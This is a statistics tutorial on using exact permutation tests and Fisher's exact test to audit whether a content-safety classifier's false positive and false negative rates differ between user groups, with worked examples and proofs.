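# Exact permutation tests for differences in a safety classifier's error rates between user groups

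## Error rates, user groups and what an exact test promises

A safety classifier is a model that flags messages it classifies as harmful or as attempts at misuse. AI companies and online platforms run these models on very large volumes of text. The models make mistakes, and their error rates may be higher for some groups of users, such as speakers of a particular dialect or people writing in a second language.

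An auditor who compares two groups will nearly always find some difference in their error rates. A permutation test checks whether that difference is larger than sampling luck would usually produce. The auditor shuffles the group labels many times, recomputes the difference after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed one. The method dates from the 1930s. It is useful here because its false-alarm rate stays within the stated level at any sample size, provided that every ordering of the shuffled items is equally likely when there is no gap between the groups.

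### What the classifiers do and what their errors cost

OpenAI's omni-moderation model is a deployed classifier for harmful content. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it takes text or images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each of 13 categories such as harassment, hate and graphic violence. The developer who calls the model decides how to use these results. In its moderation guide, OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it to human review or acting against accounts that submit flagged material, and advises against treating the scores as an automatic decision to block.

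Misuse classifiers screen requests to an AI system for dangerous help. Anthropic runs them on every request to Claude Fable 5.2 and its two predecessors, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists what they cover: offensive cybersecurity, much of dual-use biology and a narrow set of AI development tasks. A blocked request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, but if the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. In some categories, the user pays for a blocked request even if the classifier blocked it before the model wrote anything.

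So a wrong flag can mean a worse answer, an interruption, a small charge or, on a platform, a deleted post. Anthropic accepted many wrong flags on purpose. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts, the company launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, then retrained it in August 2026 so that people asking about lab results or symptoms would set it off far less often. Biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. (That figure counts justified and unjustified switches together, so it is not a fall of 85% in the rate of false alarms.)

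The opposite error, a miss, lets harm through. When a hate speech classifier misses a post, other users are left unprotected, while a wrong flag limits the writer's chance to take part in public discussion. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes the two harms in roughly these terms. When a misuse classifier misses a request, the person who sent it gets what they wanted, and the victims are third parties.

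### Four rates from one table

Each flag is checked against a reference label, which is a verdict on the message itself, from people or another model, that is treated as the truth in the audit. Counting messages by flag and reference label gives four counts, known together as the confusion table.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
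| Not flagged | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

Different divisions of these counts give different error rates:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly benign messages that the classifier flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly harmful messages that it does not flag, FN / (FN + TP). Some authors report recall, which is 1 − FNR.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly harmful, TP / (TP + FP).
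- The overall error rate is the share of all messages that the classifier gets wrong, (FP + FN) divided by the total.

The same mistakes can produce very different error rates, depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals on Facebook and Instagram at about one in ten of all removals, and at fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted. The first figure is 1 minus precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. The second figure is close to an FPR, since nearly everything people post is benign.

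Precision is a poor measure for comparing groups because it depends on how much harmful material each group sends. For example, a classifier might have an FPR of 8% and an FNR of 20% in both of two groups, each of which sends 1,000 benign messages. The first group also sends 200 harmful messages, and the second sends 20. The classifier then flags 80 benign and 160 harmful messages in the first group, for a precision of 67%, and 80 benign and 16 harmful messages in the second, for a precision of 17%. The overall error rates also differ (10% against about 8%). Yet a benign message is equally likely to be flagged in either group, which is what the FPR measures.

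A classifier that flags very little can have a low FPR and still miss many harmful messages. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 safety classifiers and found that they often erred towards misses rather than false alarms. Two groups can have the same low FPR while the classifier misses far more of the harmful messages in one of them, and an audit that compares only FPRs would not detect that difference.

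### The group that writes and the group a message mentions

"Errors by group" can refer to the group that a message mentions or attacks, or to the group that its writer belongs to. Many audits study only the first, partly because it is much easier. The auditor writes a template sentence, swaps one identity term for another, and sees whether the verdict changes, without needing to know anything about real users. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) measures misses this way, by target group, on 96 hateful templates. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services rely on identity terms such as "black", which is also a finding about words in the text.

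OpenAI acknowledges in its developer document that its model may be biased with respect to demographic attributes. It describes a partial remedy, which is to train on examples that put either a real group or a random object into the same insulting sentence. This is aimed only at bias towards groups that a message mentions. A writer's dialect can also draw extra flags, even in a message that names no group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier work that found this for writing resembling African American English. An audit of user groups tests for this second kind of disparity, and it has to use real messages, which differ between groups by much more than one word.

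### A gap of three percentage points

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 messages with a benign reference label from each of two user groups. The classifier flags 95 messages from group A and 65 from group B. The false positive rates are 9.5% and 6.5%, so the raw gap is 3 percentage points. In this sample, a benign message from group A was nearly one and a half times as likely to be flagged as one from group B.

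Some gap would appear even if the classifier treated the groups identically. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated two groups with the same true error rate of 10%. The gap between them averaged 4.7 points with 50 messages per group and 1.2 points with 800. For two groups of 1,000 and a shared rate of 8%, the same arithmetic gives an average of about 1 point. The auditor's 3-point gap is larger than that, but the average doesn't show how often chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3 points. A significance test gives that frequency.

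The test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement of no difference between the groups. For a permutation test this is normally the strong null, that the two groups' data come from the same distribution. The weak null is only that one quantity, such as the FPR, is equal in both groups. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

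The auditor fixes a significance level in advance, commonly 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, which here means reporting a gap that does not exist. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when there is a gap of a given size. A test that never rejects makes no type I errors but has no power, so a guarantee about type I errors needs to be considered alongside power.

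### A deck of 2,000 cards

Suppose an auditor writes each outcome in the example on a card, making a deck of 2,000 cards with 160 marked "flagged" and 1,840 marked "not flagged". The auditor shuffles the deck and deals 1,000 cards to pile A and 1,000 to pile B. An even deal would put 80 flags in each pile. In the real data, one group has 95 flags and the other has 65. By repeating the shuffle and deal many times, the auditor can see how often a shuffled deck gives a split at least that uneven.

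The comparison is fair only if the real data would have behaved like a shuffled deck had there been no gap. This property is called exchangeability. Items are exchangeable when reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but items can be exchangeable without being independent. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are not independent, since each flagged card dealt leaves fewer behind, but they are exchangeable because every ordering is equally likely.

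Given exchangeability, the guarantee follows from listing the gap that every possible deal would produce, including the actual deal. If the null hypothesis is true, the actual gap is a random pick from this list, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the most extreme 5% of gaps. The argument doesn't depend on the sample size or the shape of any distribution.

An auditor can bias the comparison without noticing. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives very briefly in late 2025. If an auditor happened to draw more of group A's messages from those days, group A would show more flags even if the classifier treated both groups alike at every moment. Shuffling all 2,000 messages together would then give the wrong baseline for the real data. The same problem arises if one group asks more medical questions, or if fifty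 of the messages come from a single user.

### Fisher's tea and the two senses of "exact"

People usually trace exact permutation tests to an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A woman said she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, presented them in random order and asked her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who is guessing picks the right four with probability 1/70, or about 1.4%.

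Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, point out that the tea-tasting test was strictly a randomization test, because Fisher himself had randomized the order of the cups. They find a better example of a permutation test in a thought experiment he published in 1936, in which one computes the difference in mean height between 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen, then recomputes it for every rearrangement of the 200 measurements. E. J. G. Pitman developed significance tests for samples from any population in a series of papers in 1937 and 1938. The amount of arithmetic limited such methods to small data sets until computing became cheap in the 1980s.

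The distinction matters for an audit. Fisher's calculation was justified because he shuffled the cups. Nobody assigns users to dialects at random, just as nobody assigned men to England or France at random, so an auditor has to argue for exchangeability from how the messages were sampled.

The tea experiment also shows why "exact" has two senses. If Fisher had wanted a 5% level, he could have rejected only when all four picks were right, which gives a type I error probability of 1.4%. Rejecting at three or more right picks raises it to 17/70, or 24.3%, and no cut-off gives a probability between the two. Hemerik and Goeman call a level attainable when some cut-off gives exactly that type I error probability, and they reserve the word "exact" for tests whose rejection probability under the null hypothesis equals the stated level. The other common usage, which matters for an auditor's guarantee,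 calls a test exact if its type I error probability is at most the stated level at every sample size. Fisher's test at 5% is exact only in this second sense.

Flag counts are whole numbers too, so permutation tests on them usually reject a true null hypothesis somewhat less often than the stated level allows. This also reduces their power to detect real differences. The loss is large with eight cups and much smaller in the running example, where moving one flag from one pile to the other changes the gap by only 0.2 points.

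### Why small samples are awkward for the usual formulas

*Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that most econometric methods rely on large-sample approximations. The standard test for comparing two rates divides the gap by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal curve. This works well when both groups have plenty of flags, but audits often have few because someone has to review every message. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company may label a sample using two reviewers and a third to break ties. When a category has too few reviewed samples, Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) substitutes the precision of the next broader level. That is a sensible way to estimate a total, but applied to user groups it would give a small group the average figure and erase the gap an auditor was looking for.

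The standard formula can raise too many false alarms in small samples. Suppose each group has 20 benign messages, and the classifier flags four in A and none in B. The formula gives a p-value of 0.035, which is significant at the 5% level. But if the 40 messages are split at random into two groups of 20, the chance that all four flagged messages land in A is 4,845 out of 91,390, or 5.3%, and the chance that they all land in the same group is 10.6%. So among samples with four flags in total, an auditor using the formula at the 5% level raises a false alarm 10.6% of the time. The false-alarm rate is zero with three flags, because the formula can never reject, and 9.1% with seven. When the true FPR is 10%, the rate averages about 4% over all possible totals, but the auditor has one sample with one total, and the rate for that total may be above 5%.

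Whether a sample is small depends more on the number of flags than on the number of messages. The misuse classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial. At that rate, 1,000 randomly chosen messages contain an average of 0.5 refusals, and about 61% of such samples contain none. The normal approximation is useless for samples like these. A permutation test would still keep its guarantee against false alarms, but if neither group has any flags, every permutation of the group labels gives a gap of zero and the test cannot find a disparity.

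## Stating the null hypothesis and choosing what to shuffle

In the running example, the auditor shuffles only messages with a benign reference label. An auditor could instead shuffle every message, including harmful ones, and compute the false positive rates after each shuffle, but this can more than double the test's rate of false alarms. Which messages to shuffle depends on the null hypothesis the auditor wants to test.

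### The strong null and the weak null

Let P and Q be the distributions that the data of groups A and B come from. The strong null is P = Q, and the weak null is θ(P) = θ(Q), where θ is a single quantity such as a mean, a median or an error rate. The strong null implies the weak null, but not the reverse, because two groups can have the same average score and very different spreads.

If P = Q and the messages are independent, the data are exchangeable, so a permutation test is exact for the strong null. If only the weak null holds, P and Q can differ, and shuffling then mixes messages from two different distributions in each pile. The shuffled piles no longer represent how the real piles vary, so the test is not guaranteed to be exact. *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) shows that the false-alarm rate can then be far from the stated level, even with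 large samples.

For example, suppose an auditor compares the average harm score that a classifier gives to benign messages, using 100 messages from group A and 900 from group B. The true averages are equal, but A's scores have three times the standard deviation of B's. In units of B's variance, the variance of the gap between the sample averages is 9/100 + 1/900, or about 0.091. In large samples, shuffling in effect swaps the two sample sizes in this formula, giving 9/900 + 1/100, or about 0.020. The real gap's standard deviation is therefore about 2.1 times that of the shuffled gaps, and a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 36% of the time. If the larger group has the wider spread instead, the test almost never rejects and has little power. The problem disappears if the groups have equal sizes or equal variances.

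In extreme cases the false-alarm rate can approach 100%. *Randomization Inference* also warns that an auditor who rejects the null hypothesis will usually name the group that is worse off, and may name the wrong one. If the true averages differ very slightly, the auditor may reject nearly every time and be wrong about the group in nearly half of all samples.

Auditors who want to test the strong null can use any statistic, and one that compares whole distributions can detect differences that a gap in averages would miss. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) uses such a statistic. Its test ranks the errors of all groups together, measures how far apart the groups' curves are, and reassigns the group labels while keeping each group's size fixed.

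### Why error rates are a special case

With error rates, the two hypotheses can be equivalent. The classifier either flags a truly benign message (1) or does not (0). If the auditor draws a message at random from group A's benign messages, the outcome is 1 with probability FPR_A and 0 otherwise. This is true even if some messages are much more likely than others to be flagged, because the random draw averages over them.

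Each outcome is 0 or 1, so the false positive rate determines its whole distribution, including its variance, FPR × (1 − FPR). If FPR_A = FPR_B, the outcomes in the two groups therefore have the same distribution, and the weak null implies the strong null. If the messages are also independent, the 2,000 outcomes in the running example are exchangeable, so shuffling group labels among the benign messages gives an exact test of equal false positive rates.

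When many messages come from the same user, their errors may not be independent. The errors may then cluster more in one group than in the other even though the two FPRs match, in which case the two nulls again differ.

Bertanha and Chung (2022), in *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates*, prove that the test stays exact when the group sizes are random, as long as P = Q. This matters for an auditor who pulls 5,000 messages and labels them afterwards, because the auditor cannot choose how many benign ones each group will contribute.

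Recent work on fairness testing often uses the same yes-or-no model but relies on an approximation. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) treats correct detections as independent yes-or-no draws within each group, but its test of equal detection rates is justified only as the sample size grows without limit. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) compares true positive rates and false positive rates between Black and white defendants with two t-tests, each at the 2.5% level to keep the overall level within 5%. Exact tests could replace both t-tests at the same levels.

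*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) tests whether a model gives the favourable outcome equally often in each group, ignoring the true label of each case. It uses a normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones. Because this outcome is also yes-or-no, a permutation test comparing two groups would be exact at every group size, so there would be no need to switch methods.

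### Fixing the denominator

The same argument works for any rate that is the share of "yes" outcomes in a set of messages the auditor can identify. The auditor shuffles the messages in the rate's denominator and leaves out the rest.

To compare false negative rates, the auditor shuffles group labels among the truly harmful messages, each of which the classifier either missed or caught. To compare precision, the auditor shuffles labels among the flagged messages, each of which is either harmful or benign. To compare overall error rates, the auditor shuffles labels among all messages, each of which the classifier got right or wrong.

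The auditor's sample also has to represent that denominator. Harmful messages are rare, so an audit may deliberately collect extra ones. This doesn't distort the FPR or the FNR, because each is calculated from only one class, but it changes precision and the overall error rate, which depend on the mix of harmful and benign messages. *The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT)* (Vasudevan and Kenthapadi, 2020) provides open-source code for the permutation test proposed in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020), with an option to set what percentage of the sample has a negative label. An auditor who uses this option and then tests precision is using an artificial mix of messages, which may not match real traffic in either group.

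An auditor can also test the FPR and the FNR together by shuffling group labels separately within the benign messages and within the harmful ones. The null hypothesis is that each rate is the same across groups, and the test is exact for any statistic that combines the two gaps, such as the larger of them. A rejection does not by itself show which rate differs.

### What happens when the auditor shuffles everything

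A permutation test that ignores an error rate's denominator can raise too many false alarms. Suppose an auditor has 200 messages from each of two groups, and 80% of the messages are truly harmful in one group but only 20% in the other. The false negative rate is 10% in both, so there is no gap. An auditor who shuffles all 400 messages and compares the false negative rates at the 5% level will raise a false alarm about 12% of the time.

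A few lines of arithmetic give this figure. One group has 160 harmful messages and the other has 40. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability 10% is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the variance of the real gap is

0.09 × (1/160 + 1/40) = 0.0028, a standard error of 0.053.

A shuffle of all 400 messages spreads the 200 harmful ones roughly evenly, with about 100 in each pile. The variance of the shuffled gap is then

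0.09 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.0018, a standard error of 0.042.

The true standard error is 1.25 times the one that shuffling produces. The test rejects when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors from shuffling, or 1.57 true standard errors. A normal variable is at least that far from zero 11.7% of the time.

Equal group sizes would have fixed the problem for a comparison of averages, but they don't fix it for false negative rates. The denominator of a group's false negative rate is its number of harmful messages, and shuffling all the messages changes those numbers from 160 and 40 to about 100 each. If the auditor shuffles only the harmful messages, every shuffle keeps 160 in one group and 40 in the other, and the test is exact.

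### F1 and AUC

Machine learning papers often summarise a classifier with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of the confusion table, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). A shuffle can be exact for F1 even though precision and recall have different denominators.

Shuffling within the benign and harmful classes certainly fails as a test for a difference in F1, because it tests whether the errors within each class have the same distribution in both groups. In the previous section's example, both groups have an FPR of 8% and an FNR of 20%, but one group sends 200 harmful messages and the other only 20, so F1 is 0.73 in the first group and 0.28 in the second. A shuffle within classes keeps the numbers of harmful messages at 200 and 20, so nearly every shuffled data set has a similar gap in F1, and the real gap is not unusual among them.

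Shuffling all messages fails for F1 for the same reason as for the false negative rate. F1 ignores true negatives, so its standard error depends on how many messages are flagged, harmful or both. If each group has 1,000 messages, with 400 of these in group A and 100 in group B, the shuffle evens them out to about 250 each. When the true F1 scores are equal, the standard error is again too small by a factor of 1.25.

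But an auditor can test for equal F1 scores exactly by shuffling group labels only among the messages that are flagged, harmful or both. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) uses a related quantity, F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the share of true positives among these messages. Each of these messages is either a true positive or an error, so F* is an ordinary yes-or-no rate. Since F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*), which rises whenever F* rises, two groups have equal F1 scores exactly when they have equal F* scores.

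No such set exists for AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. It is defined over pairs of messages, and very different score distributions can give the same AUC.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. In group A, every benign message scores 0.5, while 80% of harmful messages score 0.9 and the other 20% score 0.1. In group B, every harmful message scores 0.5, while 80% of benign messages score 0.1 and the other 20% score 0.9. The AUC is 0.8 in both groups. If the auditor draws equally many harmful and benign messages from each group and shuffles within each class, the true standard error of the gap in AUC is about 1.26 times the standard error that shuffling gives. In large samples, the test then rejects about 12%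 of the time at the 5% level.

Averages of several error rates have a similar defect. A group with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 15% has the same average as a group with the two figures reversed, even though the classifier treats the two groups differently.

### Studentizing the gap

For metrics like AUC, the best available remedy is usually a studentized statistic, which is the gap divided by an estimate of its own standard error:

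S = (θ̂_A − θ̂_B) / √(σ̂²_A / n_A + σ̂²_B / n_B)

Here θ̂ is the estimated metric in each group, n is the number of messages, and σ̂² is the estimated variance of a single message's contribution. The auditor recomputes the whole fraction, including the standard error, after every shuffle.

Chung and Romano prove that the test based on S remains exact under the strong null, because the guarantee holds for any statistic. They also prove that its false-alarm rate under the weak null approaches the stated level as the groups grow.

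The second result holds because S divides each gap by its own standard error. In large samples, a shuffled data set behaves like two samples from a mixture of P and Q, so the standard error of its raw gap depends on the mixture. The standard error of the real gap depends on P and Q separately, and is generally different. The division removes this difference, so the real S and the shuffled S both approach a standard normal distribution, and the cut-off from the shuffles is right for the real data. The theorem requires that the estimate behave in large samples like an average of independent contributions, one from each message, and that the variance estimates be accurate for P, for Q and for the mixture. It also requires that neither group's share of the sample shrink towards zero.

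Studentizing would also help the auditor who compares false negative rates but shuffles every message. In large samples the factor of 1.25 cancels out, and the false-alarm rate approaches 5%. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a group with 40 harmful messages, where the auditor can expect only about four misses. When a metric has a suitable denominator, shuffling only the messages in it is usually better, because the guarantee is then firm rather than approximate.

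Another option is a bootstrap, which estimates the spread of the gap by redrawing the data with replacement many times. Bootstraps work for a wide range of metrics and are convenient for confidence intervals, but as Chung and Romano note, they have no finite-sample guarantee even when P = Q.

Studentizing isn't always enough. Bertanha and Chung give the example of the largest of several gaps, whose distribution still depends on unknown features of the data after each gap is divided by its standard error. Prepivoting, a different technique, can handle that case.

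### Zero correlation is a weak null too

The same confusion can arise when an auditor measures association instead of comparing two groups. *FairTest* (2015) describes a tool that searches an application's outputs for associations with protected attributes such as race or age. The tool uses Pearson's correlation for numerical quantities, such as a user's age and the size of a model's error, and gets p-values from permutation tests when samples are small.

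Shuffling ages among users breaks every connection between age and error, so it gives an exact test of independence. Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. For example, errors might be small for middle-aged users and large in both directions for the youngest and oldest, so that they depend on age but show no linear trend. A permutation test based on the correlation can then reject the hypothesis of zero correlation far too often, even though it is true.

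DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, explain why. Multiplied by the square root of the sample size, the shuffled correlation has a variance of about 1. The real correlation, scaled in the same way, has variance

τ² = E[(X − μ_X)² (Y − μ_Y)²] / (σ²_X σ²_Y),

which equals 1 under independence but can be anything from zero to infinity when X and Y are merely uncorrelated. With a τ of 2, for example, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 33% of the time in large samples. Their remedy is again to studentize, here by dividing the correlation by an estimate of τ in the real data and in every shuffle.

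FairTest's designers knew that zero correlation does not imply independence. They wrote that they were not aiming to verify independence and that they valued a measure people could interpret. A rejection by their test is still good evidence of some dependence between age and error, but not of a correlation, which is what the tool's report appears to show.

The problem cannot occur in the running example, because zero correlation implies independence when both variables take only two values (group A or B, flagged or not).

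### A shortcut that forfeits exactness

Studentizing an arbitrary metric can be slow, because every shuffle needs a new standard error and there may be no formula for it. A faster method is to divide the observed gap by a bootstrap estimate of its standard error, and to divide each shuffled gap by the standard deviation of all the shuffled gaps. In large samples the observed and shuffled ratios are both close to standard normal, so the test is still approximately valid, but it is no longer exact, even under the strong null.

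The proof of exactness in Hemerik and Goeman (2014), *Exact testing with random permutations*, applies the same statistic to the real data and to every shuffle. If a different formula produced the real value, that value would not be a random pick from the list of shuffled values.

The shortcut can fail in a very small audit. Suppose each group has eight benign messages, and the classifier flags one message in A and none in B. The gap is 0.125 and its bootstrap standard error is √(1/8 × 7/8 / 8) = 0.117, so the observed statistic is 1.07. Every shuffle puts the single flag in one pile or the other, so the gap is always 0.125 or −0.125. The standard deviation of these gaps is 0.125, and dividing by it makes every shuffled statistic 1.00 or −1.00. Since none reaches 1.07, the share of shuffles at least as extreme as the real data is zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a disparity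 even though the classifier flagged only one message.

If the true FPR is 1 in 16 in both groups, the classifier flags exactly one of the 16 messages in 38% of samples, and the shortcut produces a false alarm in all of them. Recomputing the standard error by the same formula in every shuffle fixes this, because every statistic is then 1.07 or −1.07 and the p-value is 1.

The guarantee on false alarms holds for the full set of shuffles, or for a random selection from it that includes the real grouping. Using only balanced shuffles, which put half of each real group into each pile, may seem fairer to an auditor, but Hemerik and Goeman warn that tests of this kind can raise too many false alarms. The real grouping has all of A's messages in pile A, so it is not balanced and is not a random pick from the balanced shuffles.

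The table below lists the right shuffle for each metric, assuming that messages are independent, reference labels are correct, and the sample represents the messages counted in each metric's denominator.

| Null hypothesis: equal … | Shuffle group labels among | Guarantee against false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Truly benign messages | Exact |
| False negative rate | Truly harmful messages | Exact |
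| Precision | Flagged messages | Exact |
| Overall error rate | All messages | Exact |
| Share of messages flagged | All messages | Exact |
| F1 | Messages that are flagged, harmful or both | Exact |
| Average score of benign messages | Truly benign messages, with a studentized gap | Approximate in large samples; exact only if the score distributions are identical |
| AUC | All messages, with a studentized gap | Approximate in large samples; exact only if labels and scores have the same joint distribution in both groups |

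## Running the test on two groups

Once an auditor knows which messages to shuffle, they need to compute a p-value from the shuffles. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, they can do this by hand with a few messages or in one line of code with thousands.

### The procedure

To compare false positive rates, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Before looking at the flags, choose the significance level, the statistic, the direction of the test and the number of shuffles, m.
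2. Keep only the messages with a benign reference label, and record a 1 for each flagged message and a 0 for each of the others.
3. Compute the statistic for the real groups. Here it is the gap between the two false positive rates.
4. Shuffle the group labels among the messages, keeping the size of each group fixed, and recompute the statistic.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are m shuffled values. If there are only a few thousand possible arrangements, list them all instead.
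6. Count the shuffled values that are at least as extreme as the real one, including ties. Call this number b.
7. Compute the p-value, (b + 1) / (m + 1). With a full list, the p-value is the share of arrangements at least as extreme as the real one, which is itself on the list.
8. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below the significance level.

The direction in step 1 determines what "extreme" means. A one-sided test counts only large gaps in a direction the auditor named in advance, such as more flags in group A, while a two-sided test counts large gaps in either direction. If an auditor sees that group A is worse off and then runs a one-sided test in that direction at the 5% level, the false-alarm rate can be as high as 10%. Most audits should therefore use a two-sided test.

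The auditor can also count the flags in group A instead of computing the gap. Shuffling changes neither the group sizes nor the total number of flags, so the count in group A determines the gap. In the running example, x flags in group A mean a gap of (2x − 160) / 1,000. Both statistics give the same one-sided p-value, and using whole numbers avoids some rounding errors.

### Sixteen messages by hand

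Suppose each group has eight benign messages, and the classifier flags five in group A and one in group B. The false positive rates are 62.5% and 12.5%.

There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight of the 16 messages go into pile A. To put exactly k flagged messages there, the auditor picks k of the six flagged messages and 8 − k of the ten unflagged ones. For k = 5, that gives 6 × 120 = 720 arrangements. The full list is:

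| Flagged messages in pile A | Arrangements | Share of all arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0.35% |
| 1 | 720 | 5.59% |
| 2 | 3,150 | 24.48% |
| 3 | 5,040 | 39.16% |
| 4 | 3,150 | 24.48% |
| 5 | 720 | 5.59% |
| 6 | 45 | 0.35% |

Five or more flagged messages land in pile A in 720 + 45 = 765 arrangements, so the one-sided p-value is 765 / 12,870, or 0.059. A two-sided test also counts the 765 arrangements with five or more in pile B, which gives 0.119. Neither result is significant at the 5% level, even though the gap is 50 percentage points.

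### Why the test is exact

The auditor can compute the p-value without knowing the classifier's true false positive rate. Suppose both groups have the same rate, r, and the messages are independent. Any particular pattern of six flags and ten non-flags then has probability r⁶(1 − r)¹⁰. Given that there are six flags, every way of placing them among the 16 messages is therefore equally likely, whatever the value of r.

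The proof in Hemerik and Goeman covers any statistic and any exchangeable data. X is the list of outcomes, with group A's messages first, and G is the set of all ways to reorder the list. For a reordering g, gX is the reordered data and T(gX) is its statistic, with larger values counting as more extreme. The auditor sorts all the values of T(gX) from smallest to largest. The cut-off, c(X), is the value whose position is (1 − α) × |G| rounded up, where α is the significance level and |G| is the number of reorderings. The test rejects if T(X) is greater than c(X).

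The set G is a group in the mathematical sense, which is unrelated to user groups. It includes the reordering that changes nothing and the reverse of every reordering in G, and following one reordering in G with another gives a reordering that is also in G. Applying every reordering in G to any rearrangement of the data therefore produces the same collection of data sets, so every rearrangement has the same cut-off.

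Now let h be a reordering picked at random from G. If the null hypothesis is true,

P(T(X) > c(X)) = P(T(hX) > c(hX)) = P(T(hX) > c(X)) ≤ α.

The first equality holds because X is exchangeable, so X and hX have the same distribution. The second holds because rearranging the data leaves the cut-off unchanged. The final inequality holds because T(hX) is a random pick from the list, and the auditor chose the cut-off so that at most a share α of the values on the list can exceed it.

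Without the group property, the second equality can fail, because the cut-off might depend on which arrangement the auditor observed. Balanced shuffles break the guarantee in this way. Some smaller sets of shuffles are groups, and these are useful when messages are not independent.

The proof counts orderings of the messages, while the table above counts divisions into two piles. Both methods give the same p-value, since each division corresponds to the same number of orderings (8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion).

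### Fisher's exact test

The table of 12,870 arrangements is an example of the hypergeometric distribution. If there are N messages, K of them flagged, and n of the N go into pile A, the probability that exactly k flagged messages land in pile A is

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Fisher's exact test adds up these probabilities for all the tables that are at least as extreme as the observed one. A permutation test on the number of flags in group A is therefore the same test as Fisher's, provided the two use the same definition of "extreme".

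This makes random shuffling unnecessary for the running example. There are about 2 × 10⁶⁰⁰ ways to divide 2,000 messages into two piles of 1,000, far too many to list, but the formula needs only 66 terms, for 95 to 160 flags in pile A. Their sum is 0.0083, so the two-sided p-value is 0.0166. If the classifier had the same false positive rate in both groups, and the messages were independent, a gap of at least 3 percentage points would occur in about one in 60 samples with 160 flags. An auditor would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. The usual normal approximation gives 0.0134, which is slightly too small.

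Fisher's test treats the total number of flags as fixed. The total was fixed in the tea-tasting experiment because the woman knew she had to pick four cups. In an audit, the total depends on the sample, which makes Fisher's test conservative, according to the documentation for SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. The guarantee still holds, because a false-alarm rate that is at most 5% for every possible total is also at most 5% on average. Boschloo's and Barnard's tests do not treat the total as fixed and are usually less conservative.

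When the groups differ in size, the two tails of the distribution aren't symmetric, and auditors can define the two-sided p-value differently. One convention adds up the probabilities of all tables no more probable than the observed one. Another doubles the smaller one-sided p-value. SciPy's documentation has an example equivalent to six flags among eight messages in one group and one flag among five in the other. The first convention gives 0.103 and doubling gives 0.172. Both are valid, but an auditor who computed both and reported the smaller would lose the guarantee. In the running example the groups are equal in size, so the choice doesn't matter.

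### Discreteness and the randomized test

With 16 messages and six flags, the one-sided p-value can take only seven values. The two smallest are 0.0035, when all six flags are in group A, and 0.059, when five are. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects only when all six flags are in group A. Under the null hypothesis, this happens with probability 0.35%, about a fourteenth of the 5% false-alarm risk the auditor accepted.

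The unused part varies erratically with the number of flags. With four flags in total, the same test rejects when all four are in group A, which has probability 3.8%. With three flags, it never rejects. The running example has many more possible values, and the two-sided test rejects when one group has at least 93 of the 160 flags. Its false-alarm rate for that total is about 3.9%.

An auditor can use up the whole 5% by leaving borderline cases to chance. This idea goes back to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1952. Let M⁺ be the number of arrangements with a statistic above the cut-off and M⁰ the number exactly at it. When the real data are exactly at the cut-off, the test rejects with probability

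a = (α × |G| − M⁺) / M⁰.

In the small case, the cut-off is five flags in group A. The formula gives a = (0.05 × 12,870 − 45) / 720 = 0.831. The auditor rejects outright if all six flags are in group A. If five are, the auditor draws a random number and rejects with probability 0.831. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.35% + 0.831 × 5.59%, which is exactly 5%.

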